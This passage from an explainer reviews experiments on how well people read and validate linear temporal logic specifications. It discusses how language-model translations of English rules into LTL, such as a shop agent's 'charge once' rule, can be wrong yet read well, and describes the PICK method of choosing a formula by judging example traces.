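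*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which a wizard can cast a spell only when the formula on its card is true of the game's history so far. The researchers designed it for people who have never seen formal logic to play for 30 to 60 minutes, and say that players would need further teaching to learn the notation well. They also point out that being able to read formulas matters more as coding agents take over programming and people's work moves towards specifying systems.

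### Making readers show examples

If people go wrong because they stop at the first winning plan, making them look further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a slightly simpler game, in which blue has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Participants answered either "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50%.

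One group only had to say whether a specification was valid, while the other two had to draw routes on the map first. Calling it valid required three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and calling it invalid required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of the two groups that drew routes, a runtime monitor checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
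|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the groups that drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. Hurley and colleagues excluded participants who had given up, which left only about 15 people in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Even 67% accuracy would be far too low for checking a robot.

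The overall average of 65% isn't comparable with the 45% in the first experiment, because this test had two options rather than three. The second experiment found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications. The bias towards "valid" may therefore depend on the task, or on how the first experiment divided the invalid answers into two.

Without a monitor, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But when a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly called it valid were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to find three winning routes. Their mistake was to conclude from these that every route must win, when a single losing route is enough to make a specification invalid.

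One participant found a better method by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules prevented this, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also suggest having software display routes that only just satisfy a specification.

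### How far the game results carry over

The rules in both games were harder to read than the shop's rule. Hurley and colleagues described positions by their coordinates because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from a red player" would have made the answer too obvious. Readers of a formula about `x` and `y` have to work out what each condition means on the map, whereas the shop's rule uses `ship` and `paid`, which already have meanings. People may well judge rules like the shop's more accurately, but neither experiment tested this.

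The experiments also included few experts. Only 13 people in the first and seven in the second rated their familiarity with formal methods above the middle of the scale. Neither group had experience of this task, so a safety engineer who checked similar rules every week might do much better.

The largest difference is that the readers had to foresee every behaviour a specification allows, across a huge number of runs, while a manager who receives a witness for a single breach has to understand only one run and one rule. The results for single traces suggest that this is considerably easier, at least for people who know LTL. A poor score at validation is therefore weak evidence against using formal rules to explain a breach that has already happened, or against the answers that programmed agents give to "why" questions.

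It is stronger evidence against relying on people to approve rules in advance. Software could have solved every case in these games, because "blue wins" has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues chose a goal like this so that they could mark the answers. Real requirements, such as their example that a robot should watch out for nearby cyclists, have no exact definition to check a specification against, so a person has to judge whether it is right.

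### From English to a formula

Alamdari and colleagues expect most companies to state their rules in English and to have software translate many of them into LTL. A language model can do this if a developer gives it the rule, a list of the available propositions and perhaps some worked examples. The model has to match each phrase to a proposition, choose the operators and nest them correctly. A parser can reject a formula with a missing bracket or an unknown proposition, but it can't detect a well-formed formula that expresses the wrong rule.

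Researchers measure translation accuracy by comparing the model's formula with a reference formula written by a person. Checking whether any trace satisfies one formula but not the other is better than comparing their text, which would be too strict because differently written formulas, such as `¬F reveal_card` and `G ¬reveal_card`, can mean the same thing. A program can do this check for LTL, and Greenman and colleagues marked many of their students' formulas this way.

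This test still depends on the reference being the only reasonable reading of the English. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected `F blue`, which allows the blue light to be on already. Some people wrote `¬blue ∧ F blue`, because something can only turn on if it is off. The survey produced 19 answers that were correct under a reading the researchers hadn't intended. A language model would be marked wrong for the same answers, and a model that always guessed the researchers' reading might still misunderstand a customer.

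A high average accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has translated all of one company's rules correctly. If a model translated 95% of rules correctly and its errors were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of getting all of a company's 40 rules right. On average, two of the formulas would be wrong, and somebody would have to find them.

### A wrong formula that reads well

Suppose the shop wants its agent to charge the customer's card exactly once, and a language model returns

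`F(charge ∧ X G ¬charge)`

In English, this says that at some point the agent charges the card and after that it never does so again. That sounds right, but an agent that charges the card three times also satisfies it, because the third charge is one after which there are no more. The correct formula also rules out any earlier charge:

`¬charge U (charge ∧ X G ¬charge)`

The pair is adapted from a blue-light example in the slides for *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). People make this mistake too, and Greenman and colleagues include it in their list of errors.

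Ordinary use would not reveal the problem. The wrong formula is valid LTL, and the monitor accepts it. The monitor correctly passes a run with one charge and fails a finished run with no charge. The two formulas give different results only on a run with two or more charges, which the monitor would pass without an alarm.

Asking the model to translate its formula back into English may not help, because the English sentence above is an accurate translation and still sounds like the original rule. The tutor's mechanical translations can instead be hard to read. For one formula it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues themselves call confusing and unnatural. If a reviewer also tends to look for one run that fits the rule, as the capture-the-flag players seem to have done, a run with a single charge will satisfy them.

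### Choosing by example

A newer method asks people to judge runs instead of formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, call it PICK, for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout:

1. A language model proposes several formulas for an English rule, and a program can add variants based on known misconceptions.
2. The program takes two candidates and generates traces that satisfy one but not the other.
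3. A person says whether each trace fits the rule they had in mind.
4. The program uses the answers to eliminate candidates until one is left. If none is left, it reports the problem to the user.

For the two charging formulas, the program would show a run in which the agent charges the card twice. The shop's owner could reject that run without knowing any logic. This also avoids the main weakness in the earlier experiments, because the program looks for the awkward case and the reader only has to judge it.

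Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. The candidate formulas were ones that people had written in the earlier surveys. The median participant classified 8 traces when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 13 when there were nine. At about ten traces per rule, a company with 40 rules would have to classify about 400 traces, which is tedious but feasible.

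Those numbers measure effort, not how often people end up with the right formula. A careless answer could eliminate the correct candidate. The method also depends on the candidates, because users are asked only about runs on which the candidates disagree. For example, if the shop wants to allow a second charge after a refund but every candidate forbids it, users won't be asked about that case.
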